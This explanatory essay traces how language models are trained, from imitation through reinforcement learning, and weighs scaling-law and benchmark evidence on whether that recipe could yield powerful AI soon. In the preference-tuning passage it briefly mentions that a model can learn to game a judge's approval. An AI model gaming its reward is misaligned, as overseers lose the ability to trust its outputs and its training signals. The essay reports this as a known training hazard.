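# Short-timeline routes to powerful AI: imitating human data, then reinforcement learning, compared with the alternatives

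## The recipe and the three claims made about it

Most current thinking about how people might build powerful AI starts from large language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and then write text of their own, including computer code. Powerful AI here means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, or at least AI research, without people. Many forecasters expect that if powerful AI arrives soon, by roughly the early 2030s, its developers will have trained a model to imitate human data and then improved it by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This is a conditional view about the route, meaning the sequence of training methods, so someone who thinks powerful AI is decades away can still agree with it.

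### From raw text to a working program

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a computer picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training changes the parameters to make desired tokens more probable after particular texts, and the stages of training differ mostly in where those desired tokens come from.

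Pretraining comes first. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), describes it as a loop in which the network takes in data and makes a prediction, then the training program grades the prediction against the real data and adjusts the parameters. The loop repeats over trillions of pieces of data. For a language model, the prediction is the next token. The result is the base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to specific practical uses. A base model has learned to continue documents, which is different from doing what somebody asks.

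Suppose a user wants a Python function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value, or nothing if there isn't one. For the list 5, 5, 3, the right answer is 3. During pretraining, the network processes an enormous number of Python files, good and bad, and learns which symbols tend to follow which. The resulting base model can write Python, but if the user types in the request, it may continue with a second exercise, because web pages with one exercise often contain several. Or it may write a common beginner's solution that sorts the list and takes the second entry from the top, which returns 5.

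Some developers add a stage called mid-training, which uses the same method on more selective data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and then on another 100 billion to let it handle long documents. The team included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the model for later stages. For the coding task, this means the model is trained on many more examples of a request followed by a function that satisfies it.

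Supervised fine-tuning goes further in the same direction by training the model to reproduce good responses to requests. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete recipe from Amazon that starts from a public base model. The team fine-tuned the model on about nine million examples and scored it only on the assistant's side of each conversation, so that it learned to answer requests and not to write them. A model at this stage replies to the user with a function in the expected format. The function is often correct, but the model may still overlook the duplicates.

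Pretraining, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning are all imitation learning, since in each the model learns to reproduce existing text. Calling that text "human data" is a slight simplification. Several of the public datasets used to train Rufus-Air contain responses that other models wrote, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) lists synthetic data from other models among the training material.

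In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, or rollouts, instead of copying a text, and something grades them. When a program can grade the attempts, by running code or comparing a final answer, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described it as the new major stage of 2025. In the coding stage of Rufus-Air, the model made 64 attempts at each problem. A program extracted the code from each attempt, ran it against up to 50 tests, and gave a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise.

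In a hypothetical batch of 64 attempts at the second-largest function, 40 sort the list and return 5 instead of 3 for the list 5, 5, 3. Another 14 remove the duplicates first but crash on a list with a single number, and the remaining 10 pass every test. Training makes attempts like those 10 more probable and attempts like the other 54 less so. Over many rounds and many problems, the model should learn to handle duplicates and short lists. This stage requires tests but no human-written solutions. Chang and colleagues found that their coding stage raised the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt from 68.6% to 75.9% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems.

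If all 64 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, describes the limit directly: RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". A network with random parameters would practically never write a working function, so imitation has to come first to produce some early successes. Chang and colleagues give this as one purpose of their fine-tuning stage.

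Tests do not capture everything a user cares about, such as how easy the function is to read. Developers use preference tuning for such qualities. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. Developers apply preference tuning at different stages. Ettinger and colleagues did it before RLVR, while Chang and colleagues did it last because a model can more easily learn to game a judge's approval than a set of tests. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who want a model for reasoning or agent work often skip preference tuning.

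Real software work also involves more than writing a single function. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model on 1,700 tasks, of which 1,000 required changes to a whole code repository. On the repository tasks, the reward was the share of new checks that the change passed, but it fell to zero if the change broke anything that had worked before. For example, a correct function for finding the second-largest number would earn nothing if adding it stopped the program's sales report from running.

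For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and the later stages took about nine. This split doesn't carry over to the leading companies in 2026, where 80,000 Hours reports that RL now uses most of the training computation.

### Three claims about what suffices

People arguing about short timelines often conflate three claims about this sequence. One is that larger pretraining runs alone are enough to produce powerful AI. The later stages would still be needed to make the model answer a request instead of continuing it with another exercise, but they could stay small and inexpensive. Ability would grow through more parameters, data and computation, in line with the scaling law, the regular improvement in prediction as training computation grows.

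Another claim is that imitation followed by RL is enough to produce powerful AI. On this view, pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and the ability to make a decent first attempt at almost anything, and RL on harder and longer tasks then makes its work reliable. Developers would need many more tasks, better ways of grading them and a great deal of computation, but no new kind of learning.

Those who reject both hold that a different learning method is needed. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) bases much of his case on models' lack of continual learning, the lasting acquisition of knowledge and skill while working. After hours of trying to use language models for his own editing, he concluded that they "don't get better over time the way a human would". In the coding task, suppose the user explains that at her firm the function should raise an error for short lists. The model can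 follow the rule while the explanation remains in the text it is processing, but its parameters don't change. In the next conversation she has to explain the rule again, unless other software has stored a note, whereas a new colleague would need telling only once or twice. 80,000 Hours lists this gap as one reason progress might be slower, but accepts that more pretraining and room for longer inputs could bring models far enough anyway.

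A person can consistently reject the claim that pretraining alone is enough and still accept the claim about imitation and RL. 80,000 Hours takes a similar position, arguing that pretraining still works but its growth has slowed because developers found more effective ways to improve their models, chiefly RL. However, anyone who believes pretraining alone is enough for some milestone should also accept that the combination is enough, since adding RL would hardly spoil the result.

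A comparison in *Rufus-Air* provides some evidence for the distinction. Chang and colleagues tested three finished models that different teams had developed from the same base model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software projects, the three solved 65.6%, 50.6% and 46.0% of the tasks. The gap of nearly twenty points between the highest and lowest scores is a large difference in practical ability, and it arose after pretraining, which all three models shared. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, however, because the teams' fine-tuning also differed, and a much larger base model might have needed less of either.

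The line between the existing recipe and a "different method" is less clear than the debate suggests. For example, a model might work all day, have its results graded, and go through another round of fine-tuning and RL every night. This would use only ingredients that developers already have, and it would answer a good part of Patel's complaint. Observers could disagree about whether it was a success for the recipe or the new method that sceptics had been asking for. Such disputes are partly about words, and a forecast is easier to judge if its author says in advance what would count as a new method.

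### Sufficient for what

Each of the three claims needs a milestone to be complete. The usual label, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is not much help. The researcher Ajeya Cotra remarked in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the concept has become more watered down as it has become more mainstream. It is safer to name the specific achievement, and four come up repeatedly.

The most modest claim is that the recipe will produce AI that automates coding, meaning that it writes, tests and repairs programs on request. This falls well short of automating software engineers. As 80,000 Hours points out, they spend much of their time working out what to build, coordinating with others and understanding large bodies of existing code. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, so the engineer's output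 rises by a factor of about 1.8.

AI that automates AI research must also choose which experiments are worth running, interpret messy results and decide what to try next. Anthropic tracks a related threshold in its safety policy, which covers systems that fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It also uses a measure of speed, which is two years of progress in one. Progress could double in pace while people still make the important decisions, so a forecast of that speed-up is not a forecast of full automation.

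AI that does nearly all cognitive work is broader still, since it covers law, management, teaching and every other job that people do mainly by thinking. 80,000 Hours defines AGI similarly, as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Cotra sets a higher bar in the same interview. Rob Wiblin summarises her milestone as AI that is better than the best humans at any task a person could do remotely on a computer. Superintelligence is a further step, to AI that far exceeds people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as more capable than large organisations of humans, which is a much stronger condition than outdoing any single expert.

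The milestones can differ in both date and route. Code comes with tests, which provide the checks that RLVR needs. Much other work has no quick and clear check, and 80,000 Hours regards this as the strongest argument against very fast progress, because AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at ill-defined ones that run for months and depend on a lot of background. If so, imitation followed by RL would suffice for the coding milestone but not for the one covering nearly all cognitive work.

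AI research falls between the two, and whether the recipe can automate it may settle the rest. Suppose the recipe can automate AI research but cannot by itself produce a system that does everything else. The automated researchers might then invent a method that can. Both a defender and a critic of the recipe could say they had been right, because imitation and RL would have been enough for the first milestone but the next would have required a different method. Genewein and colleagues similarly allow for a mix of methods in the last step, from human-level AI to superintelligence. They list further scaling, new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents and recursive improvement as possible pathways, and expect that several could run at once.

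### What counts as a short timeline

A short timeline is the expectation that a named milestone will be reached by roughly the early 2030s. One person can have a short timeline for coding and a long one for nearly all cognitive work. The cut-off is a convention with some reason behind it. 80,000 Hours argues that spending on computation and the number of researchers cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. A recipe that depends on this growth should therefore either reach the milestone by about then or begin to progress more slowly.

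The short span also makes the predicted date depend on the route. 80,000 Hours estimates that developers have recently found a new driver of progress every year or two, while more fundamental advances, such as deep learning or the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), have arrived about once a decade. The roughly five years from late 2026 to the early 2030s are enough to extend a method that companies already run at full scale, but rather little time to discover a replacement, make it work and scale it up. However, the once-a-decade rate is based on only a handful of cases, and automated AI research could shorten the search.

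The inference also doesn't apply to everyone. Someone who is sure the recipe cannot work, and then learns that powerful AI arrived in 2030, should conclude that someone found another method quickly. To expect the recipe in a short timeline, a forecaster has to think that it has a real chance of working and that its success is more likely than a fast replacement.

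## What larger pretraining runs achieve, and where they fall short

The claim that larger pretraining runs alone can produce powerful AI rests on one measurement, the next-token loss. This loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation, but it is hard to say how much a given fall improves a model's capabilities.

### Why prediction teaches more than word order

The loss for each token in the training text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token before seeing it. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Pretraining lowers the average loss, which some companies report as "log-perplexity".

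Early in training, the network lowers its loss quickly by learning simple patterns, such as which words are common and that an opening bracket needs a closing one. The remaining errors are harder to remove without some knowledge of what the text describes. Suppose a web page describes a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, then shows a test that calls it on 5, 5, 3 and gives the expected result. To assign a high probability to 3, the network has to infer, in some way, what the function does. Completing the sentence "The train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at" calls for arithmetic. The network cannot memorise trillions of tokens, so learning a general rule that covers many texts usually lowers the loss more than memorising them one by one.

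*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) puts this argument in a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic. The believer says that nobody could predict the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* without understanding the gene-centred view of evolution, and that training on code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language. Patel also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They could then reconstruct the position of the pieces from the network's internals.

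The sceptic answers that compressed knowledge is not intelligence. A modern reader knows far more physics than Plato did, but is not cleverer for it. This is a fair objection to treating the loss as a measure of intelligence, though the Othello result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network only stores phrases. The loss also rewards faithful imitation, even when the text is wrong. If the text is a beginner's forum post, the best prediction includes the beginner's mistake, so a base model may be able to find the right answer and still write the wrong one.

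### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted the results with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Both terms follow power laws. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that power laws appear as straight lines on a plot with logarithmic axes.

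The 2022 paper gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered the data points from one of the paper's figures and found that these constants fitted the data poorly. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2,085.4, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their findings, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, which brings the loss to about 1.97. The original constants give a similar loss of 1.94, but with a data term of 0.163. Too little text therefore accounts for about two thirds of the avoidable loss under the original constants and about half under the corrected ones.

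Training takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic. A tenfold increase in computation, split evenly, therefore pays for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. The corrected formula then gives the following:

| Computation | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (6 × 10^23 FLOP) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
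| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the loss that remains above E. The first raises the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens from 13.9% to 14.6%, and no amount of computation could raise it above 16.2%.

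### From loss to long tasks

A gain of less than one percentage point from ten times the computation can still matter, because it is an average over all tokens. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are routine, while a handful decide whether the proof works. The same small average gain could come from slightly better punctuation or from far better choices at those few tokens.

Task length makes the relation even less direct. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds 90% of the time. On a one-step task, almost nobody would notice the difference. A single mistake is less likely to ruin real work if the worker notices and fixes it, but imitating finished documents gives a model little practice at doing so.

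One way to forecast performance on long tasks from loss is to estimate how much computation a model would need before its long texts became indistinguishable from human ones. The excess over E adds up with every token. An excess of 0.157, as in the first row of the table, amounts to 1.6 over ten tokens but 1,570 over ten thousand, enough for an ideal judge to tell the model's text from a person's. Patel's sceptic estimates that reaching this standard for a text as long as a scientific paper would take about 10^35 FLOP and about 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. The FLOP figure is better read as an upper limit on the computation needed for research, because a system can do sound research without writing exactly as people do.

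Models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3. They scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of the gain came from RL. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the RL stage at all.

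### The forecast of 2020 to 2023

The pretraining-only forecast extrapolated two patterns. Loss had followed the same law over many orders of magnitude of computation, and models with lower loss had done better on almost every test researchers tried. Companies could afford much larger runs, so if both patterns held, a model a few generations later would be able to do research, including research on AI.

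Patel's believer says that GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computation as GPT-3, and that a further 10,000-fold increase would still cost less than 1% of world output. Better algorithms and chips would make that computation go further, perhaps up to the equivalent of 100 million times GPT-4's. The believer expects that millions of copies of the resulting model would then help to build the next one. Patel himself gave a 70% probability that scaling, with progress in algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040.

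The forecast did well on its most specific claims. OpenAI predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Training on text also achieved more than some confident critics expected. As 80,000 Hours recounts, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in 2022 that no model would ever learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this with some consistency within months, and GPT-4 answered it easily.

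GPT-4 did less well on extended work. In 2023, it solved 1.7% of the software problems in SWE-bench, and Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Patel's sceptic also noted that Google's Gemini Ultra scored about the same as GPT-4 on standard tests, despite using an estimated five times the computation. The believer attributed this to Google's weaker algorithms. He also expected progress from more than pretraining alone, with models generating some of their own training data and RL beginning to work once a base model succeeded occasionally. Fewer people defended the strict version of the forecast, in which the stages after pretraining stay small, than the phrase "scaling is enough" suggests.

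### Text, money and records of long work

Under the scaling law, developers need more text each time they increase computation, but the supply of human-written text is limited. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text. After allowing for quality, repeated use of the same text, and images, video and sound, Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. Even the low end would be enough for a training run of 6 × 10^28 FLOP, about 3,000 times what GPT-4 used.

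A newer, more pessimistic estimate, from Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), has the shortage beginning in 2027. Nesov calculates that the largest runs will need 4.5 times as much text as is available in 2028, and 15 times as much in 2031. His figures imply a stock of about 200 trillion unique tokens, half the low end of Epoch AI's range. He also assumes sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and need more text for each parameter they use. Developers would respond to the 2031 shortage by training on the same text about four times and making the model about four times larger than they otherwise would. More computation would still improve models, but by less than if there were enough text.

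Such dates are somewhat doubtful, because Patel's sceptic expected high-quality text to run out in 2024, and developers have since got much more out of the text they have. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model designs. The study used at most 10^19 FLOP and fairly easy tests, so the relative gains may differ at full scale. Models could relieve the shortage further by generating data, as Genewein and colleagues expect, but learning from their own attempts at tasks goes beyond pretraining on human text.

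Money is less of a limit for now. 80,000 Hours puts GPT-4's final training run at about $40 million. It also cites a projection by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about $10 billion for a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms). Frontier models already bring in more than $100 billion a year, so the largest companies could pay for one. Running a very large model is also expensive. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the OpenAI model from early 2025, lists its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Its training run was also too large for a single cluster of chips, so OpenAI had to spread it over several.

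The scarcity of recorded long work may matter more than either. Patel's sceptic argues that next-token training data contains very few useful examples of doing a job over a month. The web has millions of finished programs and papers, but seldom the abandoned versions, the meetings and the reasons for changing course. A month-long project may produce many tokens, but it is still only one example of how to run such a project. A larger run over the same web data reduces the loss on the finished products but doesn't add the missing records.

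### The dispute over whether pretraining had stalled

In 2024, reports spread that larger pretraining runs had stopped yielding gains, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm them. According to Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5 then used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

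Pretraining had "stalled" in the sense that companies had slowed the growth of their runs. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). But the evidence was against the claim that the scaling law had broken. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, to estimate how test scores rise with pretraining computation. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the computation of GPT-4, scored on or above that trend.

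The same analysis explains why a company would slow down while the law still held. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more computation for pretraining than for all later training. New RL methods for reasoning then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on later training. Savings that large made a bigger base model a poor use of scarce chips, even if it would have been a better model. Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary, because later training would soon take up a large part of the budget.

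People with short timelines also replied that pretraining only needed to reach the level from which RL could take over, not scale all the way to powerful AI. Patel's believer had described the expected progress in 2023, from 1 success in 100 attempts to 10 and then 90, followed by harder tasks.

This reply supports combining pretraining with RL, but not the claim that pretraining alone is enough. It also leaves open how capable a base model must be for RL to work. A base model that sometimes succeeds at an hour-long programming task may never succeed at a six-month research project, and RL would then have no successes to reinforce until developers trained a better base model. Anyone who expected powerful AI soon mainly because pretraining was growing so fast should have shifted their forecast somewhat later when that growth slowed.

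### Mythos and the loss curves of 2026

80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as evidence that larger pretraining runs still improve models despite the slowdown. The model scored well above trend on a combination of benchmarks, and 80,000 Hours calls a significantly larger pretraining run the leading explanation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model documents the jump. It combines hundreds of benchmarks into one score and compares the pace of improvement before and after a chosen breakpoint. The pace rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The error bars are large because few tests were hard enough for the new model. Anthropic attributes the jump to specific advances by human researchers, but it withholds the details and doesn't give the size of the pretraining run.

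Outsiders have estimated how much compute Mythos took. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates that it took around 10^27 FLOP and that larger or better pretraining drove much of the gain. Nesov guesses 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5, a later version. *Over eight months of progress in two* also notes that Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the old trend. That fits the idea that Mythos was simply a bigger model, since a general improvement in method might have helped both.

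A disclosure from December 2026 makes the large numbers harder to believe. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to an Anthropic co-founder's statement reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 had passed 10^26 in February 2025. Mythos may be an exception, since the statement covers only "most" models, and a run below 10^26 could still be much larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. Still, the public record supports better pretraining as an explanation for Mythos at least as well as bigger pretraining, so Mythos is weak evidence that increasing size alone still improves models.

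The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are better evidence about pretraining, because they measure base models before RL. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the first. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These values come from OpenAI's own code, so they are not comparable with the losses in the table above.

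In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the evaluation organisation METR fitted a trend to the OpenAI data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

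Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the data as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued, which seems right. But the new pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catching up, and progress should slow once that backlog is gone.

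OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while two broad indexes of capability did not, which is a problem for the claim that pretraining alone is enough. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use many tokens of output to work through a problem. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time in somebody else's text, so it would not capture that skill at all.

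## How reinforcement learning turns a predictor into a problem solver

Reinforcement learning trains a model to work through a problem over many tokens, because the reward depends on the whole attempt rather than on how closely each token matches human text.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of problems. The current model makes a group of attempts, called rollouts, at each problem, from a few up to hundreds (Dylan Patel and AJ, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The attempts differ because the model samples each token randomly. A program then checks each attempt and gives it a reward, which is again 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

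The training program next has to decide how much each attempt should count. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the rule that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, A_i is that attempt's advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the rewards in the group. An older rule trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average instead.

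Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the function that finds the second-largest number, and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

The program then changes the model's parameters to make every token in a passing attempt more probable at the point where it occurred, with a weight of 1.73, and every token in a failing attempt less probable, with a weight of 0.58. All the tokens in an attempt share one weight, so a sensible line in a failing function becomes less probable along with the bug. These errors mostly average out over many groups, because sensible lines appear more often in functions that pass.

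The rule gives more weight to the rarer outcome. With one success in eight, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With seven successes, each success has an advantage of +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. The model therefore learns mainly from its rare successes early in training and mainly from its remaining mistakes later.

The full rule also limits how far the model moves. In the version in *PivotRL* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, an attempt stops affecting training once its probability has moved by a fixed fraction in the direction given by its advantage. A penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually the model before RL.

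### Why imitation has to come first

If all eight attempts fail, every reward and the mean are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. It also learns nothing if all eight succeed, because every reward again equals the mean. (In both cases the standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) In *PivotRL*, 71% of randomly chosen decision points in two collections of tool-use and software tasks produced groups in which every attempt earned the same reward.

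A theorem in the same paper shows exactly how the outcome depends on early success in an idealised case. If training finds the best balance between the reward and the drift penalty, it multiplies the odds of success on a problem by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.2, the multiplier is about 148. A model that succeeded 25% of the time would then reach 98%, and one that succeeded 0.1% of the time would reach 13%. A model that succeeded once in a million attempts would still fail more than 99.9% of the time, and a success rate of zero would stay at zero. In real training, practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones, but the model must still be able to solve some problems at the start.

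Long tasks often have success rates near zero. Suppose a model must get twenty steps right to complete a task, with an independent chance of success at each. If that chance is 10%, the model completes the task once in 10^20 attempts on average. A computer making a billion attempts a second would take about 3,000 years to reach its first success. If the chance is 95%, the model succeeds 0.95^20 = 36% of the time, and about 97% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, which gives RL plenty to learn from.

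Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models, partly because early rewards are scarce. They studied the link between the training stages in chess, where they could repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran RL on puzzles in which a single wrong move meant no reward.

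A chess model's pretraining loss was a good predictor of its strength after a given amount of RL. Models trained on more human games also improved faster during RL. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. Better imitation probably makes each unit of RL more productive in large models too, although the exact rates won't carry over because chess has a far smaller vocabulary than English.

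### Preparing the model and reusing its successes

Mid-training helps by raising the model's success rate above the range where nearly every group of attempts fails. Suppose it raises the chance of getting each of twenty steps right from 50% to 80%. The success rate on the whole task then rises from about one in a million to about one in 87. With 64 attempts per problem, roughly half of the groups contain at least one success, compared with one in 16,000 before.

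The kind of example matters as well as the number. Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuning on the correct chess moves alone with fine-tuning on possible lines of play followed by the correct moves. Among larger models, those trained on the lines of play as well were more likely to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, especially if the puzzle was hard. RL then had a wider range of correct solutions to reinforce.

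Once a model can solve some problems, developers can use its solutions as training data. 80,000 Hours gives the example of setting a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keeping only the attempts with correct answers, and training the next model to imitate them. These attempts contain the whole chain of reasoning, which web pages usually leave out. The procedure is simpler than RL because it ignores the failures, and developers can run it long after the model made the attempts. However, checking only the final answer lets through bad reasoning that happened to produce a correct one.

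Distillation is training one model to imitate the output of another, which may be larger or have had more time to think. If a model solves a problem after an hour of reasoning, a developer can train its successor to reach the answer quickly, then give the successor an hour to attempt something harder. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes long reasoning and training as two ways of spending compute to get the same thing. A developer can run a search on every question, or train the results of many searches into the parameters once.

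RL also works on tasks that require tools. The model writes a command, other software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues. For example, to add a function to a company's code that finds the second-largest number, the model might open a file, make the change, run the sales report, read an error message and try again. A single reward at the end applies to all of these actions.

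Long rollouts of this kind take a lot of compute, so *PivotRL* tests a shortcut. Training starts partway through recorded expert work, at moments when the model sometimes acts well and sometimes badly. An early version rewarded only actions identical to the expert's and scored 57.3% on a test of conversational tool use, slightly below the 58.4% for plain imitation. The exact match had rejected most of the commands that would have done the same job. A checker that accepted any equivalent action raised the score to 63.8%.

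Across four kinds of tool-based task, this method gained an average of 14.1 points over the starting model, compared with 9.9 for imitating the same expert data. But imitation did better at repairing faults in real software, reaching 37.4% compared with 32.7% for the RL method.

### From o1 to the Riemann hypothesis

Before 2023, RL on chains of reasoning did not seem to work for language models. 80,000 Hours explains that each step was too unreliable for the model to get near the answer. The first well-known success was o1, which OpenAI made in autumn 2024 by applying RL to its model GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing in 2023, while o1 scored 70%, about the same as the PhDs.

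Three months later, OpenAI announced that o1's successor, o3, had beaten the experts on the same questions. o3 also solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, while o1 had solved almost none. In January 2025, DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with R1, using a simple version of the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, partway through training, R1 began to stop mid-reasoning and reconsider its approach. Nobody had programmed that tactic, but it led to more correct answers, so training reinforced it.

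The most difficult part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, shows how much models have improved since. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the last remaining problem that no earlier model had solved, as henry reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems because a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, but neither this nor the revision comes close to explaining a rise of more than 90 points.

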